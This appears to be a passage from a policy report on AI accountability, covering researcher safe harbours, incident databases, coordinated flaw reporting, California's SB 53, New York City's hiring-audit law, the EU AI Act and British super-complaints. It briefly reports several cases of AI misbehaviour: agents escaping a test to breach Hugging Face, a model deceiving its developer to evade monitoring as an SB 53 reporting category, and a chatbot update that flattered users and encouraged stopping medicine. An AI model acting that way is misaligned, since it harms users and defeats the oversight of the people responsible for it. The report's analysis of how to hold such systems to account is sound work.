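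Of the risks in the table at the start of this section, a safe harbour mainly addresses hacking claims, breach of terms and account bans. If Facebook had offered one, it could have protected the New York University researchers and AlgorithmWatch. It would not have helped Encode or Imran Ahmed, because neither was in trouble for how they had tested a product. Congress could go further by passing a law that binds every company at once and stops any of them from withdrawing protection after an embarrassing finding. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to enable independent safety research, on the grounds that small corporate teams can't examine every risk of a general-purpose system.

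The main objection to a safe harbour is that bad actors would exploit it. Somebody who wants abusive images or help with a cyberattack could claim to be testing the safeguards, and a company that had promised not to ban testers might hesitate to ban them. The usual reply is that protection depends on what people do, so falsely claiming to do research isn't enough. A person who keeps the dangerous output, uses it or never reports the fault gets no protection. Criminals also don't need a safe harbour, since they can open another account under another name, while university researchers have to work under their real names.

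This reply is convincing for tests of bias, privacy or false advice, where a fraudulent tester gains little. It is weaker for tests that seek instructions that could help kill many people, because a company that discovers the fraud afterwards can't take the knowledge back. For those tests, it makes sense to vet researchers in advance and have them work on a monitored system. Requiring the same for all tests would protect companies from harmless experiments and leave most reporters, who have no university to vouch for them, as exposed to legal threats as they are now.

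## Systems for reporting incidents and flaws

Where an outsider should send a finding depends on whether it is an incident, a flaw or a complaint. An incident is harm that has happened. For example, if a chatbot tells a teenager with depression to stop taking prescribed medicine and the teenager ends up in hospital, that is an incident. A flaw is a defect that could cause harm, even if it has not yet. A complaint asks somebody to correct a wrong.

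| | In this case | Who receives it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | The teenager stopped the medicine and fell ill | A public incident database | Record the case so that others can study it |
| Flaw | The chatbot gives the same advice to anyone who says the pills make them tired | The developer | Repair the model |
| Complaint | The parents want the company to pay the hospital bill | The company, a consumer regulator or a court | Pay or award money, or order a change |

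One channel can't replace another, because repairing the flaw doesn't pay the parents' bill, and a settlement with the parents may leave the flaw in place.

### How the databases collect cases

Three public collections record AI incidents from around the world. The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in links, mostly to news articles. Its editors group articles about the same event and accept any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The AIAAIC repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publishing, but it also covers controversies, such as Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. The monitor also lists hazards, meaning events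 that could plausibly lead to an incident.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the OECD monitor, which held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, with the AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents. Some of the difference is duplication. The OECD monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an article about a lawsuit months after a death may become a new incident. When the researchers searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

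The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates but depends on very few people. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents by May 2024. The Guardian was the most common source, followed by The Verge and The New York Times. Nearly half of the AIAAIC incidents concerned the United States alone. Agarwal and Nene also found that the two databases had only six data fields in common, which makes them hard to combine. For instance, AIAAIC records the country and the economic sector, while the AI Incident Database records who was harmed.

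### What the databases miss

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. One of their examples of a harm that seldom gets through is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. The table shows how it might fail at each filter.

| Filter | What has to happen | How the credit-scoring case might fail |
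|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can notice it | Each applicant sees only a refusal |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | Applicants blame their income |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The bank replaces the model and deletes the old scores |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches somebody who reports it | No applicant can afford a lawyer, and no journalist hears of it |
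| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a local language |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition | Editors want a single event, and this is a pattern over years |

The losses multiply across filters, so a harm that is half as likely as another to pass each one is only 1/64 as likely to end up in the database. The harms that drop out tend to be slow, thinly spread and hard to trace to AI, and to fall on poor or remote communities. Shocking chatbot replies that go viral and fatal crashes involving driverless cars get through easily. Bias cases that surface only through lawsuits or academic surveys fall in between.

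The number of recorded incidents also rises when more people use AI or newspapers cover it more, even if the systems become no more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these effects for American users who turned to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
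| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, total harm grew while the risk in any one conversation fell, which nobody could have learned from the database entries. But the estimates are rough, because they assume that OpenAI's figures on how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, and on how often its models respond badly, hold for every chatbot. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they found only a 59 percent chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell.

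### What 1,331 incidents involving children can show

Researchers can still answer some questions with biased collections. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving people under 18, including 1,143 from the OECD monitor. For each incident, they chose the one failure most directly connected to the harm.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
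|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable setting, design or oversight | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse by a person | 297 | 22% |
| Error by the model | 196 | 15% |
| Mishandling of personal data | 59 | 4% |

Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing a model by itself can't anticipate the harms most often documented for children.

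Individual cases are enough to support that conclusion. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no account setting could have protected them. At a high school near Baltimore, weapon-detection software mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The software's mistake was ordinary, but it became serious because nobody had to check the alert before the police responded.

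The counts are weaker evidence than the cases. Two researchers separately coded a random sample of 150 incidents. Their agreement on the main failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The coders had the most trouble with distinctions within a single row of the table, such as whether a company had broken a rule or only a social norm, so the broad ranking is probably more reliable than any finer one.

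Parents also can't use the shares to judge how likely each harm is, because a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never make the news. The researchers did not code the country, the company or how each case became public, so the data can't show which companies' products do the most harm or whether journalists uncover more cases than regulators do. The data include no accounts from children themselves.

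### Reports from the people affected

People who use a system can report problems that no journalist has heard of, but somebody has to look for patterns in the reports. In the United States, for example, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects reports of illness after vaccination. One report proves little, because people fall ill for many reasons, so officials look for illnesses that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

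*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Doctors first noticed individual cases after COVID-19 vaccination, and researchers then analysed the reports and found that the added risk seemed to be confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that sorting the reports by age and sex from the start could have shown this sooner.

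The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Customers get an answer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from studying the complaints as a group. This is probably due more to the bureau's focus on single cases than to a lack of evidence, since academics have found troubling patterns in the same data.

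Both kinds of system depend on who reports. Studies of existing systems, including research on city residents' reports, have found that some groups report more readily than others. A neighbourhood may send in few complaints because its residents don't expect an answer.

Dai and colleagues propose a reporting scheme for AI called aggregated individual reporting. People report their experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and a pattern that meets a stated condition triggers action. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outsider. Developers can repair the system directly but may hide what they learn. An outsider can publish the findings or sue but knows little about the system beyond the reports.

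Suppose that a non-profit receives 100 reports of unfair refusals by a bank's loan algorithm. Sixty come from Black applicants, who make up 20 percent of all applicants. Perhaps they are just more willing to report. If they are k times as likely as others to report the same treatment, their expected share of the reports is

0.2k / (0.2k + 0.8)

This reaches 60 percent only when k is 6. Unless the non-profit has reason to think the gap is that large, the reports justify an investigation. They don't prove discrimination, because an organised campaign could produce the same numbers, and the applicants may differ in other ways.

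Informal reports can work when enough people see them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained on Twitter that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions after long use of ChatGPT, and OpenAI took no comparable step. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and retweets helped the Twitter complaints by showing how many people had the same problem. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that OpenAI could easily reverse an update but had no such remedy for harm that built up over many conversations.

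As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI in mainstream use that met their definition. Keeping one going is hard for outsiders, who often depend on grants. UberCheats, a browser extension that Dai and colleagues cite as a well-regarded earlier project, no longer exists.

### One report for every affected developer

A researcher who can reproduce a fault on demand doesn't need hundreds of other people to report it. It may be harder to find everyone who has to fix it, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal they wrote with 32 others. They say that many researchers report nothing, while others tell only one of the affected developers.

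The proposal has three main parts, along with a safe harbour for researchers:

- **A standard flaw report** would state which system the researcher tested and when, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. For a chatbot, it should also say how often the bad output appears.
- **Flaw bounties** would reward people who find faults. Many companies already pay for security holes, but often exclude other problems, such as dangerous advice.
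- **A disclosure coordination centre** would receive reports and pass them to everyone who may need to act.

The advice about medicine could travel through such a system as follows:

1. A researcher asks the chatbot about unpleasant side effects 200 times, and it recommends stopping the medicine in 30 of them. The flaw report includes the prompts, the date and the rate, which is 15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 20 percent.
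2. The centre sends the report to the chatbot's developer, to developers of similar models and to companies that have built health apps on any of them.
3. Each company tries the prompts on its own product. The researcher can answer questions through the reporting system without giving a name.
4. The companies repair their products, and any that offers a bounty for this kind of flaw pays the researcher.

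Without a centre to pass on reports, a researcher who finds a flaw in a model would have to work out which apps use that model, and companies often don't say. But the centre would hold a list of unfixed flaws that would be useful to criminals, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. It could reduce this risk by sending sensitive details only to companies that need them. It would still have no power to make a company fix anything.

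The standard report also works better for a single bad answer, which a researcher can repeat, than for harm that builds up over time. Jiao and colleagues point out that a chatbot can foster dependency over weeks without any one reply breaking a rule. Aggregated reports from users are better at revealing that kind of harm. Dai and colleagues see the two designs as complementary, and suggest that a system for collecting users' reports could reuse much of the infrastructure for disclosing flaws.

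Parts of a reporting system already existed when Longpre and Appel wrote. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run reporting programmes for companies, and the AI Incident Database was among the groups working on report formats. Many AI companies, however, offered only an email address. California has since opened an official portal, but it takes only reports of serious incidents, so researchers can't use it to report ordinary flaws.

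### California's reporting duty

A state can require developers to report harm. Experts advising California's governor outlined such a system in 2025, drawing on existing reporting systems for vaccines, aircraft and cyberattacks. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could report them voluntarily. The state would share the reports with agencies that had the power to act on them, so a report about medical advice might go to health officials. The experts recommended starting with a short list of harms and extending it with experience, because a broad definition can leave officials with too many trivial reports.

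The duty that California enacted that September is narrow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

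1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

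The teenager's hospital stay would probably not qualify, because bad advice is not usually a loss of control and one injury is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, was a much closer case, yet Goyal and colleagues say it did not trigger the duty to report. It caused no known death or injury, which rules out the first and third categories. The law counts a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a route to catastrophe, but only if it causes harm above the threshold. The fourth category comes closest. Its exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not have applied to a test of hacking skill, but the agents would still have had to deceive OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law therefore covers some warning signs, but leaves out a real attack on another company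 if the damage is small enough.

Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. They must explain why the incident qualifies and say whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Outsiders will often be unable to answer either question. The law says the office "shall" review developers' reports but only that it "may" review the public's. If a security researcher had reported the Hugging Face breach, the office could legally have ignored the report.

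Other outsiders can't follow up on a report either, because California's public-records law doesn't apply to it. CalMatters (2025) reported that the office would share reports with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. Secrecy may make companies more candid in their reports, but it prevents journalists from checking whether a company reported an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences a report will have.

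The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, it will cover incidents that the office has reviewed, so a researcher's submission may be left out if nobody opened it.

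## Laws that would require a response to outside findings

California's emergency office can legally leave an outsider's report unread. Four legal mechanisms could attach consequences to such findings. Suppose a university team shows that a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

- A right to complain lets the team file its evidence with an authority that has to accept it.
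- A duty to answer makes that authority decide what to do and give its reasons by a deadline.
- A duty to act makes the tool's maker or user repair it, withdraw it or justify keeping it once an audit has exposed the fault.
- A right to sue lets the team, or the women who applied, go to a judge without waiting for any authority.

Most of these links are weak alone. An authority that has to accept a complaint can decline to act on it, and a company with a duty to act on audits may not regard a newspaper's test as an audit. A right to sue can work by itself, as it did when Offlimits took its evidence about Grok to an Amsterdam judge, but somebody has to pay for the lawyers. The table shows which links three existing laws contain.

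| Law | Right to complain | Duty to answer | Duty to act | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's law on hiring software | Anyone | None | None | None under this law |
| EU AI Act | Anyone | Authority must consider the complaint, with no fixed deadline | Yes, for "high-risk" systems from December 2027 | Approved consumer groups |
| British super-complaints about consumer markets | Approved groups | Reasoned reply within 90 days | None | None under this law |

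### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that rely on software to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Under the New York law, the employer has to publish the 0.75 but can keep using the tool unchanged. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department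 of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched for the required documents. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5 percent) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3 percent). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it but decided that the law did not apply, because it covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The study uses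 the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had reason to keep it private, because publication could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fine. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. If an employer thinks it has a 2 percent chance of paying that, its expected cost is about $11,000.

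The State Comptroller, New York's official auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the right department. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number of calls at 12. With so few calls, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. The post also says that the city received only two complaints in two years.

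Misrouted calls only partly explain why there were so few complaints. The city asks people for the name and type of the software, which applicants would normally learn from the employer's notice. Applicants who never received a notice therefore have the least information to put on the form, even though they have the strongest grounds to complain. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city also had trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. The students had failed for the same reason.

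The law imposes no duty to act because its designers relied on publicity. They expected job seekers to avoid employers with biased software, which would make employers and vendors want fairer models. But few applicants saw a notice, and someone who needs work can't easily turn down an employer over an impact ratio. The department that enforces the law checks only whether an audit and a notice exist, and it passes claims of discrimination to the city's human rights commission. A low published ratio, such as 0.75, does not by itself start a case at either office.

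Adding a duty to correct biased tools might have made matters worse. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and a stricter duty would give them more reason to decide that it doesn't. The city would first have to limit that discretion. It could require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software, and it could collect the audits in a single public register, which it does not have now. Extending the law to vendors would also help, because employers and their auditors often can't see the training data or inner workings of a leased tool, as *Null Compliance* points out. But a city has limited power over vendors based elsewhere, so this may require a state or national law.

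In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied the audits that employers did publish. Enforcement has become stricter. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has more money and staff under Sam Levine, a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More inspections should produce more audits, but an employer whose published audit has bad results still has no duty under Local Law 144 to fix the tool.

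### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has a wider right to complain. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national office that checks whether products on sale follow the rules. A newspaper or campaign group can therefore complain without showing that the system harmed it. The authority must take the complaint into account and deal with it under its own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline and does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

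EU data protection law is stricter with regulators than the AI Act is. If someone complains about the use of their own data and the regulator neither deals with the complaint nor reports on its progress within three months, they can take the regulator to court. A similar rule in the AI Act would require regulators to respond to complaints.

Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing. If the documents don't show whether the law was broken, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. A newsroom that suspected a welfare model of bias, for example, could take its interviews to an equality commission, which could then demand the files. The commission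 could refuse the case, though, and it would have to keep confidential documents from the reporters.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act relies on a scientific panel of independent experts whom the European Commission selects. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert must name a contact at the company and give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes, but it doesn't have to. A researcher who finds a dangerous fault could try to persuade the panel to raise it, but the Act gives outsiders no right to a response from the panel.

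The Act also requires a company that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. A careful outside test could supply that reason. If the company received the test results and did nothing, a complaint to the authority could cite both the fault and the inaction. The Act gives individuals no general right to sue, but approved consumer organisations can bring collective claims for breaches that harm consumers.

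Most of this can't help with high-risk systems yet. The main duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. *Between Niti and Nyaya* notes that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery. The right to complain took effect in August 2026 as planned, so a group with evidence about a biased hiring tool can file a complaint but has few provisions of the Act to cite until the end of 2027. Evidence of a banned practice is more useful now. Someone who finds an app that still makes fake nude images, for example, can rely on the ban that took effect on 2 December.

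Hartmann and colleagues argued in 2024 that the AI Act's deeper gap is that it gives researchers and civil society no right to access data or models. The Act relies heavily on developers to check their own high-risk systems before sale. These checks test whether a system meets fixed requirements, whereas outside audits look for harm that appears in use and that the requirements may have missed. Hartmann and colleagues maintain that outsiders often need the model and its training data to find such harm. The Digital Services Act provides access for vetted researchers, but the AI Act has no equivalent, so outsiders depend on the goodwill of the company or agency. Hartmann and colleagues want future amendments to grant access at least for high-risk systems, and they want the Digital Services Act to give journalists and non-governmental organisations more access too.

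Advocates of deep access overstate how often outsiders need it. *Gender Shades* did not use it, and it added little to the fairness audits that Goyal and colleagues simulated. But there is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to the systems the Act calls high-risk. A city's welfare model or a bank's credit score usually has no public version, so outsiders lack even black-box access. A right to send test cases would help a great deal and reveal few trade secrets.

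A right to access would still not oblige anyone to respond to what outsiders find. For illegal content, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", which are approved organisations. The Centre for Future Generations observes that these tools do not apply to stand-alone chatbots.

### American proposals for third-party assessment

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, surveys the American proposals in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). They include state and federal bills, executive actions and company plans. The group's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), distinguishes five approaches. The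 table sorts them by who may assess a system, who chooses the assessor and what happens after a bad result.

| Approach | Who may assess | Who chooses | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of particular uses, such as New York's hiring law | Any independent auditor | The employer or vendor | A published summary |
| Verification organisations, as in the federal draft of June 2026 | Private bodies with a federal licence | The developer obtains the audit | Attorneys general can ask a court to intervene |
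| One national testing body | That body | Nobody needs to | Depends on the body's legal powers |
| Government approval before release | A government agency | Nobody needs to | The agency can refuse approval |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Groups the company admits | The company | The company decides what to change |

Legislation has advanced furthest on verification organisations. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws on them in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois went further in July by requiring the largest developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year. The Transparency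 Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares such auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is fair but not entirely reassuring, because companies choose and pay those firms too.

The Massachusetts Senate passed a provision in July that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such provision (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July and must agree by 5 January 2027, or the bill dies.

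The main federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of a federal AI standards centre would license and oversee verification organisations. According to *A view from DC*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, large developers would need an audit twice a year and the verification organisations would be shielded from liability.

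The value of that legal shield depends on whose lawsuits it blocks. Auditors would be freer to write harsh reports if AI companies could no longer sue over them, but would have less to lose by being lenient if victims could no longer sue auditors who ignored obvious dangers.

ML Strategies reports that the draft would also block, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. That could remove Illinois's audits, but New York's hiring law would probably survive because it regulates employers' use of a tool. A later federal text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a developer's safety framework as its procedures for dealing with catastrophic risks. An auditor checking a company against such a framework would have no reason to look at biased hiring or wrongly refused benefits.

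Proposals differ most on what should follow a bad result. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes verification organisations, compares three proposals. The federal draft would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that an outside assessor finds unacceptably risky. OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. Attorneys general are the most promising route for outsiders, because California's attorney general has already cited an outside count of Grok's images when announcing an investigation.

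Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described Fathom's campaign for voluntary testing panels, under which companies that met safety standards would gain some legal immunity. Immunity would encourage companies to join, but it would weaken the right to sue. If a company passed its test in March and a newspaper exposed a serious fault in June, the company could cite the earlier pass in its defense if people harmed by the fault sued. A law could prevent this by ending the immunity once the company received credible evidence of the fault.

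The Center for Democracy and Technology judges an assessment system partly by whether it covers the most important ways harm arises, considers the harms that affect people most, and protects the public more than it protects AI companies. It considers New York's law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended, that nobody can fully predict how people will use a general-purpose system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most, all problems that even honest assessors would face.

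They are also a good reason to include outsiders' findings in the process. None of the five approaches automatically gives a reporter or campaign group a way to start an assessment. Lawmakers could change that with little added burden by requiring each licensed auditor to invite evidence from the public before an audit and explain in the report how it dealt with each serious submission.

### The British super-complaint

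British law has a tested way to make a regulator respond to outside complaints. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a government-approved consumer group can send the competition regulator a "super-complaint" that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The regulator must publish a reply within 90 days, stating what it will do, if anything, and why. It doesn't have to agree with the complaint. Approved groups include Citizens Advice, a charity that advises the public, and the Campaign for Real Ale, which represents beer drinkers.

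In September 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies charged loyal customers more than new ones for mortgages, savings accounts, insurance, broadband and mobile phones. The competition regulator replied in December, less than three months later. It estimated the cost at about £4 billion a year and recommended changes. In January 2022, more than three years after the complaint, the financial regulator stopped home and motor insurers from charging existing customers more at renewal than equivalent new ones. The complaint was probably not the only cause, since the financial regulator had begun its own study of insurance prices in the autumn of 2018.

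The beer drinkers' group was less successful with its 2009 complaint about contracts that force pubs to buy beer from the companies that own them. The regulator answered on time but declined to act. After the group challenged that decision, the regulator consulted the public and reached the same conclusion. The group did get reasons it could dispute, which most people who expose a faulty algorithm do not get.

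Super-complaints could already cover some harms from AI. If an insurer's pricing model penalised loyal customers, the existing procedure would apply, because the law concerns the effect on consumers and not the technology. A separate super-complaint system for police forces could cover face recognition. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets eligible groups bring super-complaints to Ofcom, and these could cover a chatbot that posts abusive images on a social network. Ofcom would accept a complaint about a single service only if it were particularly important or affected a large number of people.

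Job applicants and welfare claimants are harder to help through super-complaints, because they aren't consumers of the software used to judge them. Britain also has no single AI regulator, so a group with evidence about a general-purpose model might need to complain to several offices. Parliament could solve both problems by allowing super-complaints about any automated decision system and naming one office to receive them, pass them on and make sure they were answered in time.

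A small newsroom or university laboratory would probably never gain approval, and might not want the extra work, but it could take its evidence to an approved group. Citizens Advice gathers problems from many people who could not bring a super-complaint themselves. A similar organisation for AI could check outsiders' findings, combine those about the same system and present them together, which would also make outsiders' efforts less fragmented. But the organisation would then decide which findings deserved a reply, so the law should approve several organisations with different interests.

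### Who can complain, and who can correct a decision?

A government can adopt many rules on AI without giving people a way to object to a decision. *Between Niti and Nyaya* takes its title from two Sanskrit words that the economist Amartya Sen used, one for rules and institutions and the other for what actually reaches people. It proposes four questions for any law or policy:

1. Who is affected?
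2. What harm is tracked?
3. Where can a person complain?
4. Who has authority to correct it?

A policy that answers only the first two questions gives the state information about its AI systems, but a person needs good answers to the last two to challenge a decision. New York's hiring law does fairly well on the first two, since each audit lists groups by race and sex and reports how often the tool selected them. On the third, it sends people to a hotline that has often misdirected them. The law gives nobody the authority to correct a biased tool.

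The paper also distinguishes an agency's duty from a right that a person can enforce. Under North Carolina's rules, state agencies "shall provide notice" to people whom their use of AI may affect, but the rules create no enforceable right, so a welfare claimant who gets no notice can't use them to demand one. The claimant can still appeal a refusal of benefits through the ordinary hearings and then the courts, but someone who doesn't know that software was involved has little reason to question it.

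An agency's duty is also easier to withdraw. In 2024, a federal memorandum required US agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the duty to list AI systems. Laws passed by legislatures usually last longer, though lawmakers can postpone them, as the EU did.

Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, and from January 2027 consumers will have rights to notice, correction and human review of certain automated decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, so a consumer can ask a company for a correction but cannot sue under the law if the company refuses. This protects companies from private lawsuits under the law, but enforcement depends on the attorney general's priorities and budget.

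*Between Niti and Nyaya* warns of "legitimacy before protection", the risk that officials and the public treat AI as governed because lists and plans exist, even though nobody can yet challenge a decision. The paper does not claim that this has happened in North Carolina, but it proposes ways to find out. The state plans to open a channel for public feedback on its AI by the end of December 2026. If the state is building protection in stages, the channel should name the office that receives a concern and explain what that office can do. If officials instead cite the state's published plan as a reason to wait, that would support the warning.

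The AI Act lets outsiders complain about a system that has not harmed them. Colorado's right to correction appears to be only for the consumer concerned. That suits a mistake in one person's file but is less useful against a pattern of errors, which a single consumer may never see.

### Overload, abuse and box-ticking

Regulators could receive more complaints than they can handle, especially now that anyone can produce a long, plausible one with a chatbot. The workload depends on what the law requires them to do with each complaint. Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints a year, a first reading and short reply takes two hours, and a full investigation takes 200. If an official works about 1,600 hours a year, the office would need one or two officials to reply to every complaint and about 125 to investigate them all.

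| What the law requires | Hours | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| A short reply to every complaint | 2,000 | 1.25 |
| A short reply to all, and an investigation of the 50 most serious | 12,000 | 7.5 |
| A short reply to all, and an investigation of all | 202,000 | About 126 |

A duty to answer therefore takes much less work than a duty to investigate. Officials could reduce the work further by grouping complaints about the same product and replying to them together. Britain limits the number of super-complaints by approving the groups that can bring them. A law could combine the two methods by requiring a short reply to everybody and a full, reasoned one to approved groups. New York's problem was too few complaints, so a law designed only to prevent overload may leave an office with almost nothing to do.

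People could also misuse complaints. Article 85 is open to companies as well as campaigners, so an AI developer could file complaints to slow down a rival, and a political movement could do the same to a company whose chatbot it disliked. Authorities can't ignore everyone with an interest in the outcome, because a competitor may be the only one with the skill to find a real fault. But they can require complainants to disclose their funding and business interests, let the company answer before they reach a finding, and penalise statements that the complainant knew to be false. The penalty should not apply to honest mistakes, or small groups would stop complaining. A government could also use its power to approve groups to exclude its critics, which is a reason to write the criteria into law and allow appeals to a court.

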